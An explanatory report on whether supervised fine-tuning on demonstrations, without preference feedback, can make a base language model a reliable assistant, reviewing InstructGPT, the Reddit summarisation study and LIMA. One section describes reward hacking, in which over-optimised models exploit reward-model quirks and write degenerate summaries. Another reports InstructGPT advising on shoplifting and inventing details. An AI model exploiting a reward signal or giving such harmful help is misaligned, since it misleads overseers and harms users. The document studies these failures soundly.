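# Can supervised fine-tuning on written demonstrations make a base language model a reliable assistant without preference feedback?

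## How training on written answers turns a text predictor into an assistant

A large language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. The first phase of training produces a *base model*, which continues whatever text it gets. Developers then train the base model further to make a chat assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude. In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), they train it on *demonstrations*, which are prompts with written answers, so that it becomes more likely to produce those answers. Most developers then train it on *preference feedback*, which consists of judgements, by people or by another model, about which of two or more answers is better.

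Preference feedback costs more than demonstrations and is harder to train on. In the months after ChatGPT came out, many companies doubted that they needed preference feedback. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) recalls a slogan from that time, "instruction tuning is enough for alignment" (instruction tuning is another name for supervised fine-tuning), and thinks the evidence plainly contradicts it. How far he is right depends on what demonstrations can teach a base model and how strictly we define "reliable".

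### What a base model does with a question

Before training starts, software cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026) puts a typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens and the training text at trillions of tokens, most of it from the web. In Dolma, a public training set of three trillion tokens, web pages make up 85.3%. In next-token prediction, the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary at each position in the text, and training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. To generate text, software draws a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again.

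This procedure doesn't train the model to treat a question as a request. On the web, an answer often follows a question, but in a quiz or exam paper another question may follow instead. In Lambert's example, a base model given "What is the capital of France?" may continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy.

The best-known real cases involve GPT-3, a base model that OpenAI released in 2020. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. It produced three more story prompts in French, one of them about a child whose imaginary friend lets him travel through time. When they asked what a list in a few lines of code was for, it produced four multiple-choice options and nothing else. When they asked why it is important to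 eat socks after meditating, it generated an invented question-and-answer page on socks and enlightenment.

Ouyang and colleagues chose these prompts to make a point but did not hand-pick the outputs, and they add that GPT-3 answered the code question about half the time. That rate is more informative than the frog example because it shows that the model already had the ability to answer, but the kind of document its continuation belonged to varied from one sample to the next.

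A base model may keep writing after it has answered correctly. Lambert prompted Llama 3.1 405B Base, a much stronger base model from Meta, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then continued with text about Jeb Bush, John McCain, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant from the Allen Institute for AI, answered in two sentences. Tülu 3 had preference training as well as SFT, so the comparison shows the effect of the whole training process without separating the contributions of the two.

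A base model can act as a rough assistant without further training. The request is written into a transcript of a conversation between a user and a helpful "Assistant", and the model continues the Assistant's part. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) cites an early version that put fourteen sample conversations before each request. The model is still only predicting text, but a helpful reply is now the most probable continuation. Supervised fine-tuning has to improve on this baseline by making helpful replies the default, without the sample conversations, and by making them more dependable.

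How much SFT has left to teach varies between base models. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), Liu, Chen and colleagues gave six base models 500 maths questions and had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each response tried to answer the question or merely continued the text. Given only the question, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models tried to answer every time. DeepSeek-V3-Base did so least often, and wording that set up a conversation between a user and an assistant raised the rate for the DeepSeek and Llama models. The same wording lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score on five maths benchmarks from 38.2% to 0.0%. Liu and colleagues suspect that Alibaba included questions joined to their answers in the pretraining text, which would make these base models "SFT-like" before any SFT. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) likewise describes the Qwen2.5 base models as strong at following instructions. Researchers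 who start from such a model may credit their demonstrations with behaviour it had already learned in pretraining.

### Supervised fine-tuning, step by step

SFT begins with a set of demonstrations, such as the question "What is the capital of France?" paired with the answer "The capital of France is Paris." Software writes each pair as one sequence of tokens, using a fixed pattern called a chat template. Special tokens mark where each message begins and ends and whether it belongs to the user, the assistant, or the "system" (standing instructions from whoever runs the service). When someone uses the assistant, the model receives a sequence that ends just after the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model generates the answer and then the marker that closes the turn. The software stops generating at that marker, so the response ends there instead of continuing into unrelated text.

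These markers have no meaning to a model until training gives them one. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B-Base produces gibberish when its prompt contains them, and infers that the chat format comes from later training. The inference looks right for that model, but it is doubtful as a general rule. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, also a base model, with Qwen's own chat markers, and it scored an average of 26.5%, slightly more than the 23.8% it scored with four worked examples in the prompt. Some developers presumably include chat-formatted text in pretraining.

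The training itself minimises a loss, a number that is large when the model gives the written answer a low probability. For one demonstration with prompt $x$ and answer tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots, y_T$, it is

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the answer tokens before position $t$ and the logarithm is the natural one. The sum covers the answer only. As Meta's developers explain in *Llama 2* (2023), they set the loss on the prompt's tokens to zero, so the model learns to write answers and not to predict what users type. Take an answer of three tokens, before and after some training:

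| Answer token | Probability before | Loss before | Probability after | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| Second | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| Third | 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Whole answer | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.68 | 0.38 |

The probability of the whole answer is the product of the three token probabilities, and its loss is the sum of the three token losses. More than half of the initial loss comes from the second token, to which the model assigned the lowest probability, so training can reduce the loss most there.

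Under this formula, the model predicts each token from the demonstration's earlier tokens, never from tokens it generated itself, so training does not show it how to continue after a mistake. The loss also compares the model with only one written answer. It gives no credit for a different answer that is just as good, and it penalizes a low probability on the correct date no more than an equally low probability on the writer's choice of adjective.

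For conversations of several turns, developers train on either the last assistant turn or every assistant turn, and in both cases leave the user's turns out of the loss. Otherwise SFT is pretraining with smaller updates. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, is usually ten to a hundred times smaller; Lambert gives $3 \times 10^{-4}$ for pretraining and $1 \times 10^{-5}$ for SFT in OLMo 2, an open model. SFT also takes much less compute. Ouyang and colleagues report that it took 4.9 petaflop/s-days for the largest GPT-3, about 0.13% of the 3,640 used for pretraining.

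Fine-tuning on demonstrations quickly changes how a base model replies. In an exercise in Lambert's book, a base model with one billion parameters is trained on No Robots, a set of human-written demonstrations, and its replies to the same prompts are printed every 50 updates. At the start, the model rambles, repeats the prompt and garbles the role markers. After a few hundred updates, it gives short answers and stops when it has answered.

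A change that fast suggests that SFT draws out something already present in the model. *LIMA* (2023) developed this idea into the *superficial alignment hypothesis*: a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style and format to use. Some evidence from inside models also suggests this. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to character traits. Directions from early in pretraining could still strengthen or weaken the same traits in the finished assistant. The traits were therefore available early, though this does not mean that fine-tuning adds little.

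*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) compared a small Gemma 3 model's activity before and after fine-tuning on four tasks. The overall direction of the activity barely changed (cosine similarity was at least 0.96, where 1 means no change). But when Chopra broke the activity down into finer features, the similarity in a late layer fell as low as 0.557, and some of the features that changed had nothing to do with the task. The starting model was already an assistant, so the experiment measures a second round of fine-tuning and leaves open how superficial the step from base model to assistant is.

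### Who writes the demonstrations

At first, paid writers produced most of the demonstrations. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors after a screening test, and their answers covered some 13,000 training prompts, many of which customers had sent to earlier models. The contractors had to infer what each customer wanted and skip any requests they could not understand. Meta bought 27,540 demonstrations for *Llama 2*. Its developers set aside millions of examples from other sources because a smaller, cleaner set gave better results. They also noticed that the choice of vendor alone could markedly change the model.

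Public forums are a cheaper source of demonstrations. For *LIMA*, researchers assembled just 1,000 prompts and answers, taking some from community question-and-answer sites and writing the rest themselves. They wanted varied prompts but answers in a consistent style.

Other models now write most demonstrations. Tülu 3 used about a million, mostly written by models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. Lambert says human-written sets of around 10,000 examples were the best available soon after ChatGPT's release, but that large synthetic sets now work best on most tasks. He adds that a small, focused set can still do well in a narrow domain such as plain chat.

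### What preference feedback adds

A demonstration shows the model one answer to imitate, while a comparison also shows it an answer to avoid. Comparisons can also be easier to collect, because people often find it easier to judge which of two answers is better than to write an expert one (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, *Direct Preference Optimization*, 2023).

The standard method first turns the comparisons into a *reward model*, which is a language model with its last layer altered so that it outputs a single score. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank between four and nine answers to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. For each pair, with better answer $y_w$ and worse answer $y_l$, the reward model $r$ has the loss

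$$L_{RM} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The quantity inside the logarithm is the model's estimate of the probability that a judge prefers $y_w$. If both answers get the same score, that probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. The loss is 0.13 if the preferred answer scores two points higher than the other, and 2.13 if it scores two points lower. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so their zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero.

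The formula also makes the scores look more precise than they are. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of contractors whose judgments were not in their training data with about 70% accuracy.

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) then trains the SFT model to write answers that score highly. The model generates answers $y$ to prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. What the algorithm maximises is the average of

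$$r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{SFT}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{SFT}$ is the SFT model it started from, and $\beta$ sets how strongly $\pi$ is penalized for moving away from that starting point. With $\beta$ at 0.1, an answer that has become a hundred times as probable as it was under the SFT model loses 0.46 points of reward. The penalty is needed because the reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data. Without it, $\pi$ can drift towards odd answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly, or collapse into a few stock replies. The penalty also makes RLHF depend on SFT from the start, because training on the demonstrations produces the model that $\pi$ has to stay close to.

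*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) does away with the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues began from a known fact about the RLHF objective, namely that its best solution has an exact form: take each answer's probability under the SFT model, multiply it by $e^{r/\beta}$, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. One can turn this formula round and write the reward in terms of the two models' probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The pairwise loss uses only differences between rewards, so the prompt term cancels, and what remains is a loss on the language model itself:

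$$L_{DPO} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{SFT}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{SFT}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Each update raises the probability of the better answer and lowers that of the worse one, and the update is larger for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. In practice this is much like SFT, with a fixed dataset and no sampling during training, but the loss has a second term, for the worse answer, that the SFT loss does not have.

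### Four tests of reliability

OpenAI wanted its models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and Ouyang and colleagues had contractors check answers for specific faults, such as attempting the wrong task, ignoring an explicit constraint or making up facts. Those checks cover much of what a user would mean by "reliable", but not whether the model also behaves well on prompts and samples that nobody checked. Adding that requirement gives four tests of reliability.

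A reliable assistant does what the user asks, however the user phrases it, and keeps doing so over several turns. InstructGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues built from GPT-3 with both demonstrations and RLHF, often replied in English to requests in other languages. It also did worse when a request had several conditions, such as a request for ten films from the 1930s set in France.

A reliable assistant avoids false claims and admits ignorance. Nobody can yet compare a model's statement with what the model "believes", so Ouyang and colleagues used narrower measures. They checked whether the model invented details when the prompt already held all the information it needed, and how it scored on TruthfulQA, a set of questions for testing truthfulness. A model can also admit ignorance too readily. InstructGPT, for example, replied that there was no way to accurately predict what happens when a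 cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed.

A reliable assistant declines harmful requests but not harmless ones. Both conditions are needed, because a model that refused everything would meet the first. The developers of *Llama 2* trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because they saw tension between the two. Harm is also hard to measure. Ouyang and colleagues stopped asking contractors whether an answer was "potentially harmful" because this required too much guessing about how someone would use the answer.

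A reliable assistant also answers well on unfamiliar prompts and across repeated samples. Software draws each token partly at random, so one good answer is weak evidence of reliability. GPT-3 would have answered the code question correctly half the time. Prompts unlike the training data are harder still. InstructGPT's training set contained few questions with false premises, and the model responded to the question about eating socks with several theories about why people need to eat them.

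So a model with preference training could fall short on all four tests in 2022. The tests are better for scoring models by degree than for passing or failing them. A fair trial of demonstrations alone should measure how high such a model scores and how much preference feedback would add.

### Indirect preference feedback

A fair test also needs a model that has had no preference feedback. Such a model is hard to find because judgements of quality can enter SFT through the choice of demonstrations, the choice of checkpoint (the saved version of the model that developers keep), or a teacher model that had preference training. These are all forms of *indirect preference feedback*. The updates still use the SFT loss and no reward model, but someone's ranking of answers has shaped the result.

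The most cited SFT baseline comes from Ouyang and colleagues, who trained their SFT models for 16 passes over the demonstrations and chose the final version by its score from the reward model. The models were overfitting after one pass by the usual measure, loss on held-out demonstrations, but further passes still raised both the reward-model score and human ratings. Without preference data, OpenAI might well have stopped much earlier and kept a worse model.

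Choosing which demonstrations to train on can convey far more information than that. According to Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*, OpenAI made davinci-002 by SFT on human demonstrations and highly scored model outputs, and introduced RLHF only with davinci-003. For *Llama 2*, Meta automated this kind of selection by sampling several answers to a prompt, using a reward model to pick the best, and fine-tuning on that one. A researcher who selects the forum answers with the most votes is similarly using the preferences of the forum's readers.

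Preference feedback most often enters supervised fine-tuning through teacher models, which now write most demonstrations. GPT-4o's answers reflect OpenAI's preference training, and a base model that learns to imitate them picks up some of the effect without training on any preference comparisons itself. This influence can also begin in pretraining. Liu and colleagues note that Alibaba used question-and-answer data from a chat model when it pretrained Qwen2.5-Math, so earlier preference data may have influenced even the "base" model.

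"Without preference feedback" can therefore mean two things. The strict reading requires that people wrote the answers and nobody ranked them, that the base model's pretraining text contains no assistant output, and that the checkpoint was chosen without a reward model. The loose reading requires only that no comparison or reward score enters the loss. Meta's fine-tuning on the answers that its reward model scored highest counts as SFT under the loose reading, but Meta's developers listed it as a form of RLHF.

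## Human judges compare models trained with and without preference feedback

Researchers can find out what preference feedback adds by showing people two answers to the same prompt, one from a model trained only on demonstrations and one from a model that also had RLHF, and asking which is better. OpenAI published the two best-known experiments of this kind in 2020 and 2022. Much of the later argument about SFT and RLHF starts from them, but the largest model in either was GPT-3, so their percentages are not good estimates for a current assistant.

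### Summaries of Reddit posts (2020)

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models on a single task, summarizing posts from the forum site Reddit in fewer than 48 tokens. The demonstrations were summaries that Reddit users had added to their own long posts under the label "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). After filtering, the dataset held 123,169 posts, more than half of them from a forum about relationships.

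The researchers trained the supervised baselines by fine-tuning models of 1.3 to 13 billion parameters for one pass over these summaries. This comes close to the strict reading of "without preference feedback" because Reddit users wrote the demonstrations and the researchers filtered them by simple rules such as length and profanity. The pretraining text also could not have included answers from ChatGPT, which did not yet exist.

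Paid judges compared 64,832 pairs of summaries to produce the preference data. Before they saw the post, they wrote down what they thought each summary meant, which exposed ambiguities that someone who had already read the post would miss. The researchers trained the judges, answered their questions in a chat room and dismissed the weakest. On a subset of the comparisons, judges agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. The researchers then trained a reward model on the comparisons and used its scores for RLHF.

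In the final test, judges chose between a model's summary and the one the post's author had written. A model that imitated the authors perfectly would win about half of these comparisons. The supervised model with 13 billion parameters came close, winning 43%. The RLHF model with 1.3 billion parameters, a tenth of the size, won 61%, and the one with 6.7 billion won roughly 70%. To beat the authors so clearly, a model needs some information about which summaries are good, and the demonstrations did not contain it.

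The RLHF models did better partly because they wrote longer summaries, which judges tended to prefer. When Stiennon and colleagues corrected for length, the larger RLHF model's win rate fell to about 65%, and they estimate that length explains about a third of its lead over the supervised model of the same size. On a scale of 1 to 7, judges gave the top overall score to 45% of the larger RLHF model's summaries, 20% of the supervised model's and 23% of those written by the original posters. The biggest improvement was in how much of the post's important information the summary covered.

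The researchers then had the same models summarise news articles, which none of them had trained on. The RLHF model scored 5.25 out of 7 and the supervised model 4.41, but a supervised model of the same size trained on news summaries scored 5.40. On this task, training on news demonstrations therefore worked about as well as preference feedback on other kinds of text, although the news-trained model also wrote summaries nearly twice as long. Copying the first three sentences of each article scored 6.23, higher than any of these models, so the ratings are a rough measure of summarising skill.

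Learning to imitate summaries taught the supervised model very little about ranking them. The researchers took pairs of summaries and checked how often judges preferred the one to which the supervised model gave the higher probability. This happened 54% of the time for pairs written by the 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model, and 47% of the time for pairs from the RLHF model, which is no better than a coin toss. The choices of the reward model, which was trained on human comparisons, matched the judges' 70% and 62% of the time.

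The other result suggests that the gain came from the comparisons more than from the reinforcement learning algorithm. Instead of training further, one can sample many summaries from the supervised model and keep the one that the reward model scores highest. Judges found these summaries about as good as those from RLHF at the same average reward. The supervised model could therefore already write summaries of that quality some of the time, and the reward model picked them out. This fits the view that SFT leaves a model with abilities it uses unreliably.

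The experiment does not show that money is better spent on comparisons than on demonstrations. Collecting the comparisons took thousands of hours of paid work, while the demonstrations were text that Reddit users had already written. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that a fair test would have the judges spend a similar amount of time writing high-quality demonstrations, and that they could not afford to run it. A supervised model trained on such demonstrations would have imitated better writers, and might also have beaten the Reddit users.

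### What happens when training pushes the reward too far

Stiennon and colleagues also tested how far they could optimise a model against the reward model before its summaries got worse. They trained a series of models against an early version of the reward model, each with a different penalty for diverging from the supervised model, and had judges compare the results with summaries written by the posts' authors. Light optimisation improved the summaries. Further optimisation lowered the judges' ratings even though the reward model predicted more gains, and eventually summaries with higher predicted reward were rated worse.

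The worst samples are barely English. One Reddit user had written that he was 28 and wanted to learn gymnastics. The over-optimised summary began, "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" The rest contained swearing and pleas for help. Summaries of other posts, including ones about a broken fridge and a jealous girlfriend, follow almost the same template.

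Some of this may come from quirks in the reward models that the researchers measured separately. When a person improved a summary by shortening it, the largest reward model scored the new version higher only about two-thirds of the time, while human judges preferred it three-quarters of the time. A smaller reward model scored a summary higher about two-thirds of the time when "What should I do?" was added to the end, even on a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. Optimising a model hard enough for such a reward could plausibly produce the pleas for help that end the over-optimised summaries.

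Training for the models in the main results stopped well before this point. The average log-ratio in the RLHF penalty, one measure of distance from the supervised model, was 14 for the larger RLHF model, 18 for the smaller, and 250 for the one that wrote about gymnastics. SFT cannot fail in this way because it has no reward to exploit. A developer who adds RLHF has to decide when to stop training, and needs fresh human judgments to do it well.

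### InstructGPT (2022)

Summarising is one narrow task. Ouyang and colleagues applied the same method to whatever OpenAI's customers asked for, which ranged from stories and brainstorming to classification. The training prompts came from its 40 or so contractors and from customers, in very different proportions at each stage:

| Training stage | Prompts from contractors | Prompts from customers |
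|---|---|---|
| SFT | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 |

The main test used prompts from customers who had contributed nothing to training. The SFT stage used few customer prompts, while the later stages used tens of thousands. OpenAI also built several training items from a single contractor instruction by swapping the worked examples, so the contractors' prompts were less varied than if each had used a different instruction. Some of RLHF's advantage may simply come from training on more customer prompts.

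On that test, the contractors liked the RLHF models' answers most, followed by those of the SFT models, GPT-3 with a carefully written prompt, and GPT-3 without one. Training mattered more than size, as contractors preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. A second group of contractors, who had not produced any of the training data, ranked the models in much the same way, so the RLHF models had not just learned the tastes of the people who trained them.

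The most quoted result is that the largest InstructGPT beat the largest SFT model 73.4% of the time (±2 points), so contractors preferred the SFT answer about a quarter of the time. InstructGPT beat the well-prompted GPT-3 71% of the time (±4 points). If SFT was better than prompting, InstructGPT should have beaten the prompted model more often than it beat the SFT model, but it did so slightly less often. The margins overlap, so the two figures don't contradict each other, but they leave open the possibility that training on 13,000 demonstrations improved only a little on a good prompt.

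The choice of demonstrations also mattered. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned two other versions of GPT-3, one on about a million examples from FLAN and one on about a million from T0. These are public collections of standard language-processing tasks rewritten as instructions. Against the SFT model, the FLAN version won 29.8% of comparisons and the T0 version won 26.8%. Both did about as well as GPT-3 with a good prompt.

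The researchers attribute this to public datasets favouring tasks a computer can mark, such as classification and question answering. Those tasks made up about 18% of what customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. So 13,000 demonstrations written for the purpose beat a million examples from public datasets, a finding that *LIMA* later took much further. SFT results therefore vary widely with the data, and someone who had tried only FLAN or T0 would have underrated the method.

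### How good the SFT baseline was

Models trained only on demonstrations were already in use before InstructGPT had any RLHF. Few people sent instructions to the original GPT-3, so OpenAI asked contractors to invent prompts and answer them, and trained a first model on the results. It released a test version of that model in early 2021. Customers tried it and its successors on the Playground, a web page for experimenting with OpenAI's models, and their requests became the customer prompts in the table above. The RLHF versions were the default by January 2022, when OpenAI announced them in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022). So for much of the previous year, paying customers found models without RLHF useful enough to keep using them. This is real evidence for training on demonstrations, but a model can be useful to people who are experimenting without being very reliable.

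However, preference feedback also influenced the baselines in the experiment. OpenAI used reward-model scores to pick the SFT, FLAN and T0 checkpoints. It also used them to choose the prompt for GPT-3, after two researchers had each spent an hour looking for good wording. This probably strengthened the baselines and narrowed the gap.

Ouyang and colleagues relied on the reward score because it predicted human preference better than loss on held-out demonstrations did. Human ratings kept rising after the SFT models had started to overfit, probably because a model that concentrates probability on its own wording has a high loss when a contractor worded the answer differently, but may still write a better answer.

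The RLHF models also started from different SFT models than this baseline, ones that had been trained for only two passes over the demonstrations, with some pretraining text mixed in. So the 73.4% comes from comparing models from two separate training runs, not one model before and after RLHF. The difference probably matters little, since the researchers found that RLHF's results were not very sensitive to the starting model, but it makes it harder to credit a particular change in behaviour to the reward.

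### Which model invented more

The InstructGPT results are also used as evidence in an argument about hallucination. On tasks such as summarising a supplied article, contractors found invented details in 41% of GPT-3's responses and 21% of InstructGPT's, which Ouyang and colleagues present as a gain from their method. The results table in OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* gives 41.4% for GPT-3, 17.2% for InstructGPT and 7.8% for the SFT model, which was trained only on demonstrations. The two documents give different figures for InstructGPT, but on either figure it invented details more than twice as often as the SFT model.

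In April 2023, Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restated an argument by OpenAI's John Schulman that SFT teaches a model to make up facts it does not know. A commenter, eminorhan, objected that the SFT models in the InstructGPT paper's chart made things up less than the RLHF models. Another commenter, tomatopuree, replied that the chart pools three sizes of model. On tomatopuree's reading of the appendix charts, which separate the sizes, SFT models made things up less only at 175 billion parameters, and that advantage was smaller than RLHF's lead in attempting the right task and obeying explicit constraints.

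If tomatopuree is right, the result doesn't justify a general rule about SFT. But the result still matters, because the largest model is the one OpenAI most wanted to improve. OpenAI's table probably describes that size, since its toxicity scores match those Ouyang and colleagues list for their 175-billion-parameter models. A gap of nine percentage points is also large when the lower rate is 8%.

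A likely cause is that the SFT model wrote less. Contractors' answers averaged 38 tokens for their own prompts and 88 for customers' prompts. One prompt is a request for a shopping list based on a stuffed zucchini recipe that gives almost no quantities. The contractor's demonstration is a single line of ingredients. InstructGPT's answer includes eight zucchini, a pound of ground beef and a baking temperature, details that are not in the recipe. A person ranking answers could easily prefer the fuller list without checking it. OpenAI does not print the SFT model's answer, so the example shows only how far RLHF had moved from the demonstrations. Tasks based on a supplied text also made up 27% of the SFT data, against 19% of the reward model's data, which may have helped.

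Neither commenter mentions that Schulman's argument is about a different situation. He was concerned with questions that a model has to answer from memory, and the contractors' check covered only cases where the facts were in the prompt. TruthfulQA is closer to what he had in mind. It has 817 short questions, many of which invite a popular misconception, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. These are the automatic scores that Ouyang and colleagues give for their largest models, together with toxicity scores from 0 to 1 on a separate set of prompts:

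| Model (175 billion parameters) | Answers true | Answers true and informative | Toxicity, no instruction | Toxicity, told to be respectful | Toxicity, told to be offensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 28% | 25% | 0.231 | 0.233 | 0.285 |
| SFT | 52% | 27% | 0.211 | 0.199 | 0.256 |
| InstructGPT | 71% | 69% | 0.234 | 0.196 | 0.400 |

SFT nearly doubled the share of true answers but hardly changed the share that were both true and informative. About half of the SFT model's true answers were informative, compared with almost all of InstructGPT's. On this test, the SFT model avoided many falsehoods by giving noncommittal answers, and RLHF led to more informative ones.

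The size of that effect is doubtful. In their acknowledgements, Ouyang and colleagues thank two of TruthfulQA's creators for pointing out that the automatic scores exaggerated the RLHF models' gains. When people scored the answers, the improvement over GPT-3 was significant but small. It also depended on model size and the prompt. At 1.3 billion parameters, InstructGPT gave true and informative answers 28.5% of the time and the SFT model 26.7%. When the models were told to reply "I have no comment" unless they were certain, the largest InstructGPT's score for true and informative answers fell to 31.5%, against 20.6% for SFT.

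The 2022 evidence is mixed, with SFT better at sticking to a supplied text and RLHF better at giving correct answers from memory. Later work favours reinforcement learning but is not conclusive. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), SFT on corrected answers reduced hallucination much less than reinforcement learning did, in a single run that the researchers did not fully evaluate. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) reports that models trained with both SFT and reinforcement learning tended to become more accurate on factual questions, while models trained with only one of the two tended to become less accurate. Neither paper isolates the effect of preference feedback, because the first takes its reward from features inside a model and the second compares finished models from several developers.

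### The least toxic model was the least preferred

In the toxicity experiment, models had to continue the openings of sentences, many of them offensive. With no further instruction, the SFT model had the lowest automatic toxicity score. Human raters read the three largest models' continuations of 1,729 openings and also found the SFT model's the least toxic, but they liked them least and judged them the least natural as continuations. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the SFT model was writing very short or degenerate replies. A low toxicity score is weak evidence of good judgment, because a model can look safe by saying almost nothing.

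The last column of the table shows that RLHF had instead made the model better at following instructions of every kind. When told to be respectful, InstructGPT was about as mild as the SFT model. When told to be as biased and offensive as possible, it was far more toxic than either of the other models. This was by design, since the contractors producing the training data were told to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, InstructGPT suggested switching bar codes and befriending an employee.

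For the final evaluation, OpenAI reversed the order and told contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. The contractors therefore judged InstructGPT by a different standard from the one used to train its reward model. InstructGPT still won, which makes its lead more impressive in one respect. But the result is weak evidence of how RLHF affects safety when the rankings reward safe behaviour, since nobody ranked answers that way to train this model.

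### What a win rate leaves out

InstructGPT was trained with more human data and compute than the SFT model. Its reward model learned from rankings on 33,000 prompts, and training the largest version took 60 petaflop/s-days of compute, about twelve times as much as SFT. Like the summarisation study, the experiment didn't test what would happen if contractors spent the ranking hours writing more demonstrations instead. It shows that demonstrations plus a large amount of preference data beat demonstrations alone, but not whether a developer with a fixed budget should buy rankings or more demonstrations. That depends on how much cheaper it is to judge an answer than to write one.

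The extra training also hurt reading comprehension. On SQuADv2, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the passage, the largest GPT-3 scored 64.3 out of 100 without worked examples. SFT lowered that to 57.7, and plain RLHF lowered it to 43.7. OpenAI then mixed ordinary next-token training into RLHF, which brought the score back up to 59.9, and called the resulting model InstructGPT. Contractors liked InstructGPT and the plain RLHF model about equally, so their preferences, the main measure of quality, did not reflect plain RLHF's drop of more than 20 points on SQuADv2.

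The contractors were also guessing at what customers wanted, and usually only one of them judged each comparison. Their preferences could create new faults, because the reward model learns a contractor's preference for a careful tone whether or not the caution is warranted. Ouyang and colleagues think InstructGPT hedged on simple questions partly because they had told contractors to reward humility.

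A win rate is also an average over prompts. A model could reach 73.4% by being slightly better on most requests and dangerously wrong on a few, or by being much better on three-quarters of them and slightly worse on the rest. A user who needs a reliable assistant would want to know which is true, and how often the model fails when given the same request again. Pairwise preferences don't measure either, however many a developer collects.

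## Experiments with small sets of carefully chosen answers

*LIMA* fine-tuned LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta, on just 1,000 demonstrations, compared with about 13,000 for InstructGPT. It used the ordinary SFT loss and no reward model. People often liked the resulting model's answers at least as much as those of assistants trained with RLHF.

### Where the 1,000 demonstrations came from

| Source | Demonstrations | Average answer length (tokens) |
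|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 523 |
| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 | 530 |
| wikiHow articles | 200 | 1,811 |
| Reddit stories and poems | 150 | 274 |
| Super-Natural Instructions, a public task collection | 50 | 92 |
| Written by the researchers | 200 | 334 |

WikiHow articles supplied about half of all the answer text because they are long. The researchers also took high-scoring questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and the top answer to each, provided that answer scored at least 10. Software then removed answers that were very short or very long, used the first person or referred to other answers. The researchers picked Reddit pieces by hand from the most upvoted posts. When they wrote answers themselves, they often acknowledged the question before answering it, because early tests suggested that a consistent format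 helped.

Preferences therefore entered the training data through the votes. They also influenced the choice of the final model. The researchers trained for 15 passes over the data and picked a checkpoint by hand from between the fifth and tenth passes, using 50 held-out prompts. They couldn't rely on held-out loss because it got worse while the answers got better, as OpenAI had also found. LIMA meets the loose definition of training without preference feedback, because its loss used no comparisons, but it doesn't meet the strict one.

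### How LIMA compared with RLHF models

The test used 300 new prompts, 230 written by a second group of the researchers and 70 taken from Reddit. The researchers admit that this second group had a lot of contact with the group that wrote training prompts, so the two sets of prompts share some assumptions. Each model answered each prompt once. Crowd workers then saw two answers and said which was better, or that neither was significantly better.

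| Opponent (April 2023) | LIMA's answer equal or preferred | Opponent's answer preferred |
|---|---|---|
| DaVinci003 (OpenAI) | 65% | 35% |
| Bard (Google) | 58% | 42% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 46% | 54% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 43% | 57% |

The middle column counts every tie in LIMA's favour, so its figures are not win rates, although people often quote them that way. LIMA's answer was equal or preferred in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, which means GPT-4 won the other 57%. When the researchers used GPT-4 as the judge, it preferred LIMA's answer to its own in 19% of comparisons. If ties are counted in GPT-4's favour instead, its answer was "equal or preferred" in 81%. With only 300 prompts, chance could also move each figure by five or six percentage points.

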